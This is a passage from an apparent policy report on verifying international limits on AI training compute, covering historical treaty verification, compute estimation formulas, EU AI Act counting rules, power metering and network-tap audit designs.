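The two governments got round this by holding a demonstration outside the treaty. The Americans wanted to measure yield with a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. A US official told the Los Angeles Times (November 1987) that the treaty could reach the Senate within six months if the Soviets accepted CORRTEX. In May 1988 the governments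 signed an agreement to hold the demonstration, called the Joint Verification Experiment. It consisted of two explosions, on 17 August in Nevada and 14 September in Kazakhstan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side measured both with its own equipment. The Senate consented to the treaty on 25 September 1990, two years after the second explosion.

According to press reports of the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The excess was within the method's stated error of 30%, and US officials said the test had been legal. If any single reading above 150 had counted as a violation, the United States would have broken the treaty at its own demonstration. A schedule therefore has to specify, before anyone takes a measurement, how much error is allowed.

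The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Participants thought working together mattered most. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* that the two sides had built trust step by step. He regarded the experiments as the key to all their later collaboration.

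van der Vink and Paine are less impressed. They argue that good enough verification was available all along. By combining Z independent methods that each have an uncertainty factor K, an analyst can reduce the random error to

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining three kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two, would give a factor of about 1.5. With calibration and stations inside the Soviet Union, the figure would have come close to the 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX, and the Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion. On this account, two administrations that wanted to keep testing used doubts about verification to put off a complete ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But he and van der Vink quote a former Pentagon official, Frank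 Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued CORRTEX for its limitations, because the more time negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to resist a complete ban. CORRTEX needs a cable beside the bomb, so it cannot detect an unannounced explosion.

A government that disliked a compute cap could use the same tactic by demanding ever more precise checks on declared training runs, each reasonable in itself, while nobody worked on finding undeclared ones. Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed one. The seismic group handled this better, and NORSAR recommends evaluators who know the system well but do not operate it, and evaluation procedures that are ready before development begins.

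### Waiting for a date: chemical weapons, ozone and electric cars

If a schedule uses fixed dates, no party can delay it by refusing to declare a stage successful. The usual problem with fixed dates is that the work is not finished in time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, set a timetable for destroying chemical weapons. A state that had them was required to finish testing its first destruction facility within two years of entry into force. It had to destroy 1% of its most dangerous category of weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. The 1% deadline worked as a demonstration with real weapons, since a state could meet it only by running a destruction plant.

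The United States and Russia, which held the largest stockpiles, both missed the ten-year deadline. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the delay to complications in the process and environmental concerns. The other parties extended both deadlines to April 2012, the latest date the convention allowed, but neither country met it. Russia finished in 2017. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. By then, eight countries had destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention.

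The parties did eventually destroy everything they had declared, after a delay of sixteen years. The rules for extensions probably helped. Under the convention's *Order of destruction*, a state that expected to miss an intermediate deadline had to request more time at least 180 days in advance, and the other parties had to approve the request. States therefore had to explain each delay to the other parties, and missing a deadline didn't release them from the duty to destroy the weapons. It also helped that inspectors could watch the destruction and count what remained.

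The ozone treaty is a rare case of governments bringing a timetable forward. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels from mid-1989. They also agreed to cut both to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Article 6 required them to review these limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At the first review they decided to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, apart from essential uses, and in 1992 they moved the date to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a dedicated fund.

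Under Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol, every party reports its production, imports and exports each year, and its consumption is calculated as production plus imports minus exports. Parties can also check these reports against measurements of gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, American government scientists found that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions then fell.

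California had less success with electric cars. In 1990 its Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. No affordable battery gave a car the range that most drivers wanted, and the board was counting on a firm deadline to produce one. In 1995 a panel of experts advised that advanced batteries would not be ready in time. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and accepted promises from the carmakers to put up to a few thousand demonstration vehicles on the road. The 10% quota for 2003 stayed in the rules, but the board later let carmakers meet most of it with very clean petrol cars, and a lawsuit by carmakers delayed the rest. Plug-in cars passed 10% of new sales in California only around 2021.

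The board had in effect scheduled limited operation before anyone had run a proper pilot, and it arranged the pilot only in 1996. The ozone negotiators started with a freeze that companies could achieve with existing methods, and chemical firms were already developing the CFC substitutes needed for the harder cuts. A deadline can speed up work on something engineers roughly know how to make, but it is a much less reliable way to get something invented. Some of the tools proposed for compute verification are closer to the 1990 battery, which still had to be invented, than to the CFC substitutes.

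### Combining dates and results

A schedule can fix the date of a decision and let test results determine what happens next. Suppose the parties agree that independent evaluators will report on the network-tap pilot on 1 March. If the tap passes, limited operation begins, and if it fails, the parties use a cruder check that everyone already understands, perhaps a cap on cluster speed with inspectors who count the chips. Neither side can then gain an unrestricted year by stalling. The fallback has to be unpleasant for both parties, or the one that minds it less will hope the tap fails.

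In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment suggested a related approach to nuclear tests. The superpowers would start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which existing methods could verify, and immediately begin building a network designed to monitor explosions of 1 to 2 kilotons. They would review the limit periodically and lower it as the network was shown to work. Parties to a compute agreement could similarly start by limiting the very largest clusters and installing equipment that could also monitor smaller ones. They would then extend the limits to smaller sites as the equipment's error rates became known. This would allow an agreement to impose binding limits from its first day without relying on untested tools.

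### How much less time there is for AI

The seismic group worked for twenty years before there was a treaty to sign, and destroying chemical weapons took twenty-six years. Even the CFC phase-out in industrial countries took more than eight. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run would be 64 times bigger after three years. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort, but nobody has yet built such a system. Both of their main designs rely on a neutral data centre that rival states can inspect and trust, and the researchers say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one, or how quickly.

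However, much of the delay in the older cases was political. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the agreement on the joint experiment, their laboratories carried out both explosions within four months. Compute trials should be easier to repeat than nuclear tests, since engineers can run thousands of small workloads while they wait for the results of a large one. Stages can also overlap. The 1995 seismic pilot ran alongside the treaty negotiations, and NORSAR found that its staff could keep developing the data centre while operating it daily.

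The limited-operation stage is hard to shorten because a large training run lasts for months, so even one full cycle of declaring a run, checking it and settling a dispute takes most of a year. Pilot results also go out of date. By the time a network tap reaches routine use, developers may have replaced the chips and cables on which it was tested, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan, which carried seismic waves from nuclear tests, was the same in 1996 as in 1976. Training also releases nothing as distinctive as a seismic wave or a CFC, so outsiders are less likely to catch a false declaration while the inspection system is incomplete.

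Delay also has different consequences for chemical weapons and AI training. If the owner of a chemical stockpile misses the deadline for destroying it, the stockpile does not grow, and the owner can still destroy it years later. If a developer finishes an over-limit training run before the verifier is ready, the model already exists, and anyone who has copied its parameters can keep it.

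## How compute use is measured, compared with emissions

The 2023 proposal for a rising compute limit took the Paris climate agreement as its model. Governments calculate most of their national emissions totals from records, much as outsiders estimate training compute. The objection that instruments can detect carbon dioxide (CO2) but nobody can physically measure compute is partly right, but it overstates how much of the world's emissions anyone measures directly.

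### Gas meters and fuel records

Large coal-fired power stations in the United States have had gas meters in their smokestacks since the 1990s. The meters record the concentration of CO2 and the speed of the gas, and a computer uses these readings to calculate the tonnes of CO2 released. Cars and home boilers have no such meters, so statisticians multiply activity data, such as the amount of fuel burned in a year, by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each unit of fuel produces. They calculate emissions from most coal the same way. Burning a tonne of hard coal produces about 2.4 tonnes of CO2, so a country that burns 100 million tonnes reports about 240 million tonnes of CO2.

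The calculation is fairly reliable because nearly all the carbon in the coal ends up in the air. The carbon content of coal varies, but a laboratory can measure it from a sample. Fuel records can be a larger source of error. In 2015, China's revised statistics showed that it had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported.

An estimate of compute has the same structure as an estimate of emissions, with chips and running time in place of fuel, and utilisation in place of the emission factor. Utilisation is the weak point because it depends on the developer's software as well as the chips and can change from day to day, so a laboratory cannot determine it by testing a few chips.

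Compute also leaves no lasting residue. Scientists could check countries' reports on CFC-11 by measuring the gas in the air, even years after factories had made it. A chip that has finished a training run is no different from one that has spent the month running models for customers, and nobody can tell from a trained model's parameters how many operations produced them. But while the chips are running, an observer can count them, meter their electricity, detect their heat and record the traffic on their cables. A verifier therefore has to collect evidence during the run, or make sure that the developer keeps records it cannot alter afterwards.

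### Two formulas

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compare two ways of estimating training compute. One is to count operations from the design of the model. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

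The 6 comes from adding the operations in the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This requires two calculations for every layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs, so it takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of models and chips, calls its version of the formula a heuristic but has found it reasonable in practice.

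In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only these active parameters count in the formula. It also leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but this matters little at ordinary lengths. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

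The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The manufacturer publishes a chip's peak speed. Utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice, is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier calculations.

### One training run, estimated both ways

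Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Counting the operations gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Now suppose the developer uses 16,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

16,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate, the 16,000 H100s need about a million seconds, or 11.5 days, to do the 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The two methods agree because the example assumes that everyone knows the utilisation. An outsider might know only that the model was trained on 16,000 H100s for 11.5 days, and would have to guess the utilisation.

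| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60% | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The estimate is proportional to utilisation, so its usual range leaves a threefold uncertainty. Here every estimate is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the same chips had run for 18 days, the estimates would range from 4.9 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the outsider could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

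Regulators also have to guess at utilisation. In one worked example, the European Commission took a developer's disclosed figure of 370,000 hours of H100 time for a model, assumed 50% utilisation and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 30% would have given 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

When developers have published enough information to use both methods, the two estimates are usually close. Erben and colleagues compared 23 such pairs and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, this mean is within about 18% of each.

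Opinions differ on which method is better. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes the formula based on the model as more precise and often preferable. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes also prefer it for the organisation's database of models, because hardware estimates usually require assumptions. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, because it works for any training technique and a cloud company or other outsider can help confirm the number of chips. The formula, by contrast, depends on the model's design and the size of its training data, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. Each side seems right for its own purpose. A developer that knows everything about its model should count operations, while a verifier that must not learn too much has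 to start from the chips and narrow down its estimate of their utilisation.

### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Utilisation can also mean two things, depending on which operations are counted. Model FLOP are the operations that the mathematics of training requires, which the formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates. Hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chips perform, which can be considerably more numerous.

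The main reason is a shortage of memory. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. Engineers often have the chips discard the activations and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. In the worked example, the total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 hardware FLOP, although the model and its training data are the same. Chips that are 40% busy by the hardware count are then 30% busy by the model count.

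Sensors outside a chip respond to everything it does, but the EU does not count recalculated activations. An inspector who measured this run's hardware FLOP correctly would therefore overstate the compute that counts under EU rules by a third. The developer would have to disclose how much its chips had recalculated, and the inspector would need a way to check that figure.

Running time alone is an even poorer guide to compute use. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), a paper about software that reads chemical diagrams, lists useful compute and elapsed time for its largest training runs. One run performed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations in 22.9 hours and another performed 3.7 × 10^18 in 37.9 hours, so the first did about five times as much per hour. The researchers did not report utilisation, because that would have required a verified chip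 count and one consistent definition of useful FLOP across all archived runs. If a small team can't reconstruct these figures for its own work, a verifier should not expect to reconstruct them for a company that had no duty to record them.

### What the EU counts

The most detailed rules in force for counting compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the timetable for its rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

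As a general principle, a developer counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex applies this principle to several hard cases.

| Type of operation | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Training on the same data again | Yes |
| Recalculating activations to save memory | No |
| Operations on low-precision numbers | Yes, the same as any others |
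| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the original model from which another model learns by imitation | No |
| Training models whose parameters go into the final model | Yes |
| Testing the finished model | No |

Developers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training ends, but it makes the threshold imprecise. A developer could report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 10^25. As with CORRTEX, an agreement between rivals would need to settle in advance whether such a report counts as a breach.

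### Repeats, number formats and failures

Training compute includes every pass over the data, because the chips repeat the work each time. In an example from the European Commission, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that counted the data only once would report less than 1% of that compute. Researchers also count repeats. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), for example, counts tokens every time they are presented to the model. A verifier therefore needs to know both the size of a data set and how many times the developer trained on it.

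Number formats are harder to account for. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues defend this on the grounds that, for the same number of operations, a model trained at high precision is only marginally better. The rule is simple, but an outsider using the hardware method has to know the format. If the developer in the worked example had used 8-bit numbers throughout, at the same utilisation, its chips could have done twice as many operations in 11.5 days. An inspector who assumed 16-bit numbers would report 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it.

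In some experimental models, nearly every parameter is a single bit, and simple additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for these models, because the operations use about a thirty-eighth of the energy. That would reduce the worked example to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This adjustment is based on energy rather than the number of operations, so it is difficult to reconcile with the rule of counting every operation equally. It would also give developers a strong reason to adopt such formats under a cap. Heim and Koessler wanted the EU to write "operations" into its threshold instead of "floating-point operations", so that the choice of number format would not matter.

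The EU does not count failed runs toward a model's training compute if the developer learned something from them but did not use the resulting parameters or data. This exclusion makes sense when the total is a proxy for what one model can do. It works less well for a limit on research, such as the AI Futures Project's 5% share for capabilities work, because failed runs are part of the research. The verifier must also check that a run was really a failure, which is hard to tell from chip and electricity use because failed and successful runs use both in the same way. A developer could call a run a failure, keep the parameters and continue training from them later.

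Outright failures probably account for a small share of compute in most projects that publish a breakdown. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports that failed runs, pilots and tuning settings took about 1,000 of the 48,000 H100-hours in its original study. The share may well be much higher for a company developing a new kind of model.

### Data and skills from other models

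Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data. If the data are private, the EU counts the forward passes that produced them, including those for rejected samples. Suppose a model writes 100 equally long answers and the developer then trains the same model on the best 10. Writing takes 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes 6, so the total is 100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260 units, of which more than three-quarters was for writing. A developer that counted only the training would report 60 units.

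Erben and colleagues had advised against counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledged that the preamble to the AI Act explicitly includes it. They argued that auditors cannot easily tell such data from human writing, and that a company's total should not depend on whether it generated the data or bought it. The Commission's exemption for public data partly addresses the difficulty of identifying synthetic data but may create a loophole. A developer could publish a data set it had generated and exclude that compute from its total, though its competitors could then use the data too.

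Data from outside suppliers also cause a practical difficulty, because the hardware method works only for chips the developer can observe. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports about 3,500 H100-hours for generating tasks and environments, plus about $2,800 in fees for using other companies' closed models. Nobody could convert those fees into FLOP without help from those companies.

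In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For example, a teacher with 700 billion parameters might train on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and then generate a trillion tokens for a student with 70 billion parameters. Generating these tokens takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 4.2 × 10^23. If the data stay private, the developer reports about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for this stage, a small fraction of the EU's threshold, because the teacher's own training doesn't count. The student may nevertheless have acquired skills that would have taken far more compute to learn from ordinary text. But counting the teacher's training in full would overstate the compute behind each student, since one teacher can train hundreds of them.

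The two European documents also treat combined models differently. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest single figure, 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that developers could exploit this to hide compute. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's rule is safer for a cap on training runs, because otherwise a developer could split a forbidden run into ten permitted ones.

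### Inference inside reinforcement learning

The compute total for reinforcement learning depends heavily on whether it covers only updating the model or also generating and scoring answers. Researchers have not agreed on what to count even for GRPO, one of the most widely used methods. GRPO often runs each answer through a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it.

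| Paper | What it counts for each answer | Operations per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|
| *Planner-R1* | Updating the model | 6 |
| *Neural Thickets* | One forward pass, the reference model and the backward pass | 8 |
| *Reuse your FLOPs* | Writing the answer and updating the model | 8 |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Writing the answer, the reference model and updating the model | 10 |

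*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has the fullest count, two-thirds higher than the lowest. *Neural Thickets* (2026) and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) both give 8 but include different things in the count. The lowest figure, in *Planner-R1* (2025), comes from the training software's built-in counter, which covers only updates to the model. The paper acknowledges that generating the answers typically takes compute of the same order of magnitude. A developer that copied its software's figure into a legal declaration could therefore leave out a large part of its training compute without intending to deceive anyone.

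PPO, an older method, trains a second model alongside the first to estimate how well an attempt is going. *Neural Thickets* counts 14 operations for PPO, assuming that both models are the same size. The EU excludes compute for training such auxiliary models, which would apparently bring the figure back to 8. Answers still have to be scored, and the annex does not specifically mention running a model to do this. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, counts the compute this takes. In each reinforcement-learning stage, the models' developers set aside 32 Nvidia B200 chips for a model that judged answers and counted those chips as a separate block in the EU's hardware formula.

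Inference can account for a very large share of training compute. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned entirely by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11, some 540 times less. They would count all of it as training compute, because the games were useful only for training that program. If language-model developers move further toward this kind of training, most of what legally counts as training compute will be inference.

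### What power readings show

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a power meter records how hard the chips are working whatever the developer declares. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its database of GPU clusters give a formula for the most power a site should need:

peak power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

System overhead covers the other equipment in the servers, for which Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.82. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total electricity divided by the share that reaches the computers, and mainly reflects cooling. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. With a PUE of 1.2, the 16,000 chips in the worked example would need

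700 × 16,000 × 1.82 × 1.2 ≈ 24 million watts

or 24 megawatts. If the operator declares 16,000 H100s and the meter shows 40 megawatts, something is missing from the declaration. If the meter shows a small fraction of 24 megawatts for months, most of the chips must have been idle, and the site cannot have completed a training run that needed all of them. Even without knowing the utilisation, a verifier can set an upper limit on the work done, since no chip exceeds its peak speed.

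Deriving an exact number of operations is much harder. A chip uses power to move data as well as to calculate, and the energy per operation depends on the number format, the software and the temperature, so two jobs with the same power draw can differ considerably in FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved problems. Researchers still need a reliable way to predict the best achievable utilisation, and the expected power pattern at that utilisation, for a given workload and cluster. Baker and colleagues want that prediction for compute accounting, in which a verifier compares the total work the chips could have done with the work the developer has declared and shown to be genuine.

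Patterns in power use over time also give only clues to what the chips are being used for. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips calculate in unison and then pause to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When chips serve customers, demand tends to follow the time of day. But a developer could hide the rhythm of training by filling the pauses with pointless calculations or smoothing the load with batteries, and operators already have reason to do this because sudden swings can disrupt the electricity grid. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think classifying workloads from power readings is likely to be difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. They consider it more feasible if temporary access to the code is given to inspectors, who could then record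 what known workloads look like on those particular chips.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to identify from chip activity, even when the measurements haven't been falsified. When a model generates practice answers for its own training, the chips do the same kind of work as when it generates answers for customers, and a perfect meter might show no difference. To distinguish the two, the verifier has to trace where the answers went.

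## Checking that a declared training run was what the developer says

Meters and chip counts put an upper bound on how much work a cluster could have done, but they don't show what the work was. The most direct check is recomputation, in which the verifier repeats a sample of the declared work and compares the results with the record. The sample can be small, since a developer who falsified even 1% of the record will probably fail at least one of a few hundred random checks. The harder problems are obtaining a record that the developer could not have invented afterwards, and checking it without learning how the developer builds its models.

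### Snapshots and re-running in an early scheme

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed one of the first detailed schemes for checking training runs. The chips' firmware (their built-in software) would occasionally take a snapshot of the model's weights and store a hash of it. A hash is a short string, computed from data, that changes completely if anyone alters the data and that nobody can use to work out what the data were. The developer would also keep a training record containing the code, the settings, the data in order of use, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals).

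Under Shavit's proposal, an inspector would collect hashes from a random selection of chips and ask the developer which training run each hash came from. To test the answer, the inspector would pick two checkpoints from the run, load the earlier one, repeat the training on the recorded data and see whether the result matched the later one. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could train on a large number of unrecorded chips.

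The evidence in this scheme comes from inside the chip, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's firmware and on hardware that the prover holds. More recent designs take the evidence from network cables, because the verifier can fit its own device to a cable in an existing data centre.

### From a network cable to a verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026) describes how a cable-based system could work from start to finish. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, published the design as a working draft so that experts could find its mistakes. It assumes that the prover and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and that neither trusts the other's chips. The prover may want to break the agreement in secret, and the verifier may want to steal the prover's models. Since neither wants to be caught, every attack has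 to stay hidden, which makes defence much easier than against an enemy who attacks openly.

Cankaya's worked example is one customer's request to a model. The request enters a group of servers over a cable, the chips compute an answer, and the answer leaves over the same cable. A network tap copies all traffic on the cable without interpreting it and computes a hash for each batch of data. These hashes are the commitments, and the verifier receives only them. The data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

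The prover has to be sure that a tap built by its rival sends only hashes of the traffic. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the prover a copy of the tap's output, which the prover compares with hashes computed from its own copy of the traffic. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or exact shape of its light pulses, so the prover's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, then sends it on at times the prover chooses. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the prover forwarded the right hashes.

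The prover stores the data, or whatever it needs to reproduce the data exactly, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job. At any later date, the verifier can challenge the prover on randomly chosen hashes. The challenge enters a sealed auditing environment inside the prover's site through a link that physically carries light in only one direction. The prover then supplies the data behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the computation.

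The auditing environment holds at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They come from different supply chains, so a single hidden flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each computer checks that the supplied data match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares its answer with the recorded one. It can also establish whether the job was training or inference, and whether the model was on an approved list. The computers then compare verdicts and release one only if they all agree. By default, the released verdict contains little more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

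Rerunning a large model's computation requires AI chips that are too complex for anyone to vet. Cankaya proposes rerunning it on a fast, untrusted machine and comparing the outputs on a much simpler one. The fast machine receives the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, so it can match that output only by doing the computation.

If the prover cannot supply data that match a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, and the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree with each other. A malicious machine could use disagreements to leak information to the outside, one bit per disagreement, so the parties would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

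Checking a training run takes more than recording the traffic that enters and leaves the building. During training, the chips exchange gradients, which determine how each parameter should change, and all of this traffic may stay inside. Taps at the building's edge would record the training data going in and perhaps a finished model coming out, but not how many times the developer trained on the data. To find that out from the edge traffic alone, the verifier would have to repeat the whole run. Verifying a cap on training compute therefore requires evidence from the middle of the run, either checkpoints sent to storage or gradients sent between chips.

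The design could help check reinforcement learning, where the same chip activity may serve customers or produce training data. Once the prover has committed to its models' answers and its training data, the auditing computers can check whether the answers appear in the data.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose the record consists of equal segments, each of which the verifier can re-run separately, and a share p of them is false. One random check misses the false segments with probability 1 − p, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. So

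chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Cankaya gives figures for other sample sizes. The last column shows what the verifier can conclude if every check succeeds.

| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | False share ruled out with 95% confidence |
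|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | above 0.03% |

The formula does not depend on the total number of segments, so the verifier learns as much from 300 checks of a billion segments as from 300 checks of a million. But the formula gives only a share of the developer's compute, while a compute cap limits the absolute amount. If a developer's chips perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, 1% of that is 10^25, the EU's threshold for a single model. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the size of MIRI's proposed limit, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks, and ten times as many if the developer had ten times the compute.

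Re-running that many segments takes little compute. A 100-day run contains 144,000 one-minute segments, so repeating 300 of them uses about 0.2% of the original compute. An auditing cluster a hundredth the size of the original would need about three weeks, provided it could hold the model.

Storage is more of a constraint, because the verifier can re-run a segment only from a saved starting point. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), calculate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100 training steps takes 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster, but doing so for a million steps would take about 810 petabytes. Developers would therefore save copies less often, and the verifier would have to start from the last one before the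 segment it wanted to check.

The arithmetic assumes that the record is complete and that no work bypassed the taps or took place in a hidden facility. The sampling must also be unpredictable. A prover that knew which segments the verifier would choose could keep those honest and cheat in the others, so it must commit to every segment before the verifier chooses.

The formula also requires that checking a false segment always exposes it. If checks catch only half of the false segments they examine, 300 checks detect a 1% false share with a probability of 78% instead of 95%. If segments differ in size, the verifier should select them with probability proportional to their compute, because a few very large ones could contain most of it.

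### What taps would cost

Answers to customers are mostly text, so traffic at the edge of a data centre is light. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, starts from a group of 256 chips worth about $10 million. Running a DeepSeek model, it would produce about 385,000 tokens a second, and each token leaves in a package of about 250 bytes:

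385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second

A cheap network card can handle that traffic. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya estimates 600 gigabits a second. Even after multiplying this by 100 to allow for other traffic, he estimates that the parts would cost only about $885,000, excluding design, installation and guards. That would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which was about $9.3 billion. Similar equipment already works in adversarial settings. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of such devices to record and timestamp its trading traffic.

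Cankaya expects taps inside the building to cost 0.3–0.5% of the price of the data centre for the storage network, and 0.2–1.5% for the network between the chips. He thinks the taps could probably hash all the storage traffic but only random samples of the traffic between chips. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is still uncertain whether splitters leave enough light for a reliable signal at these speeds. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether they do.

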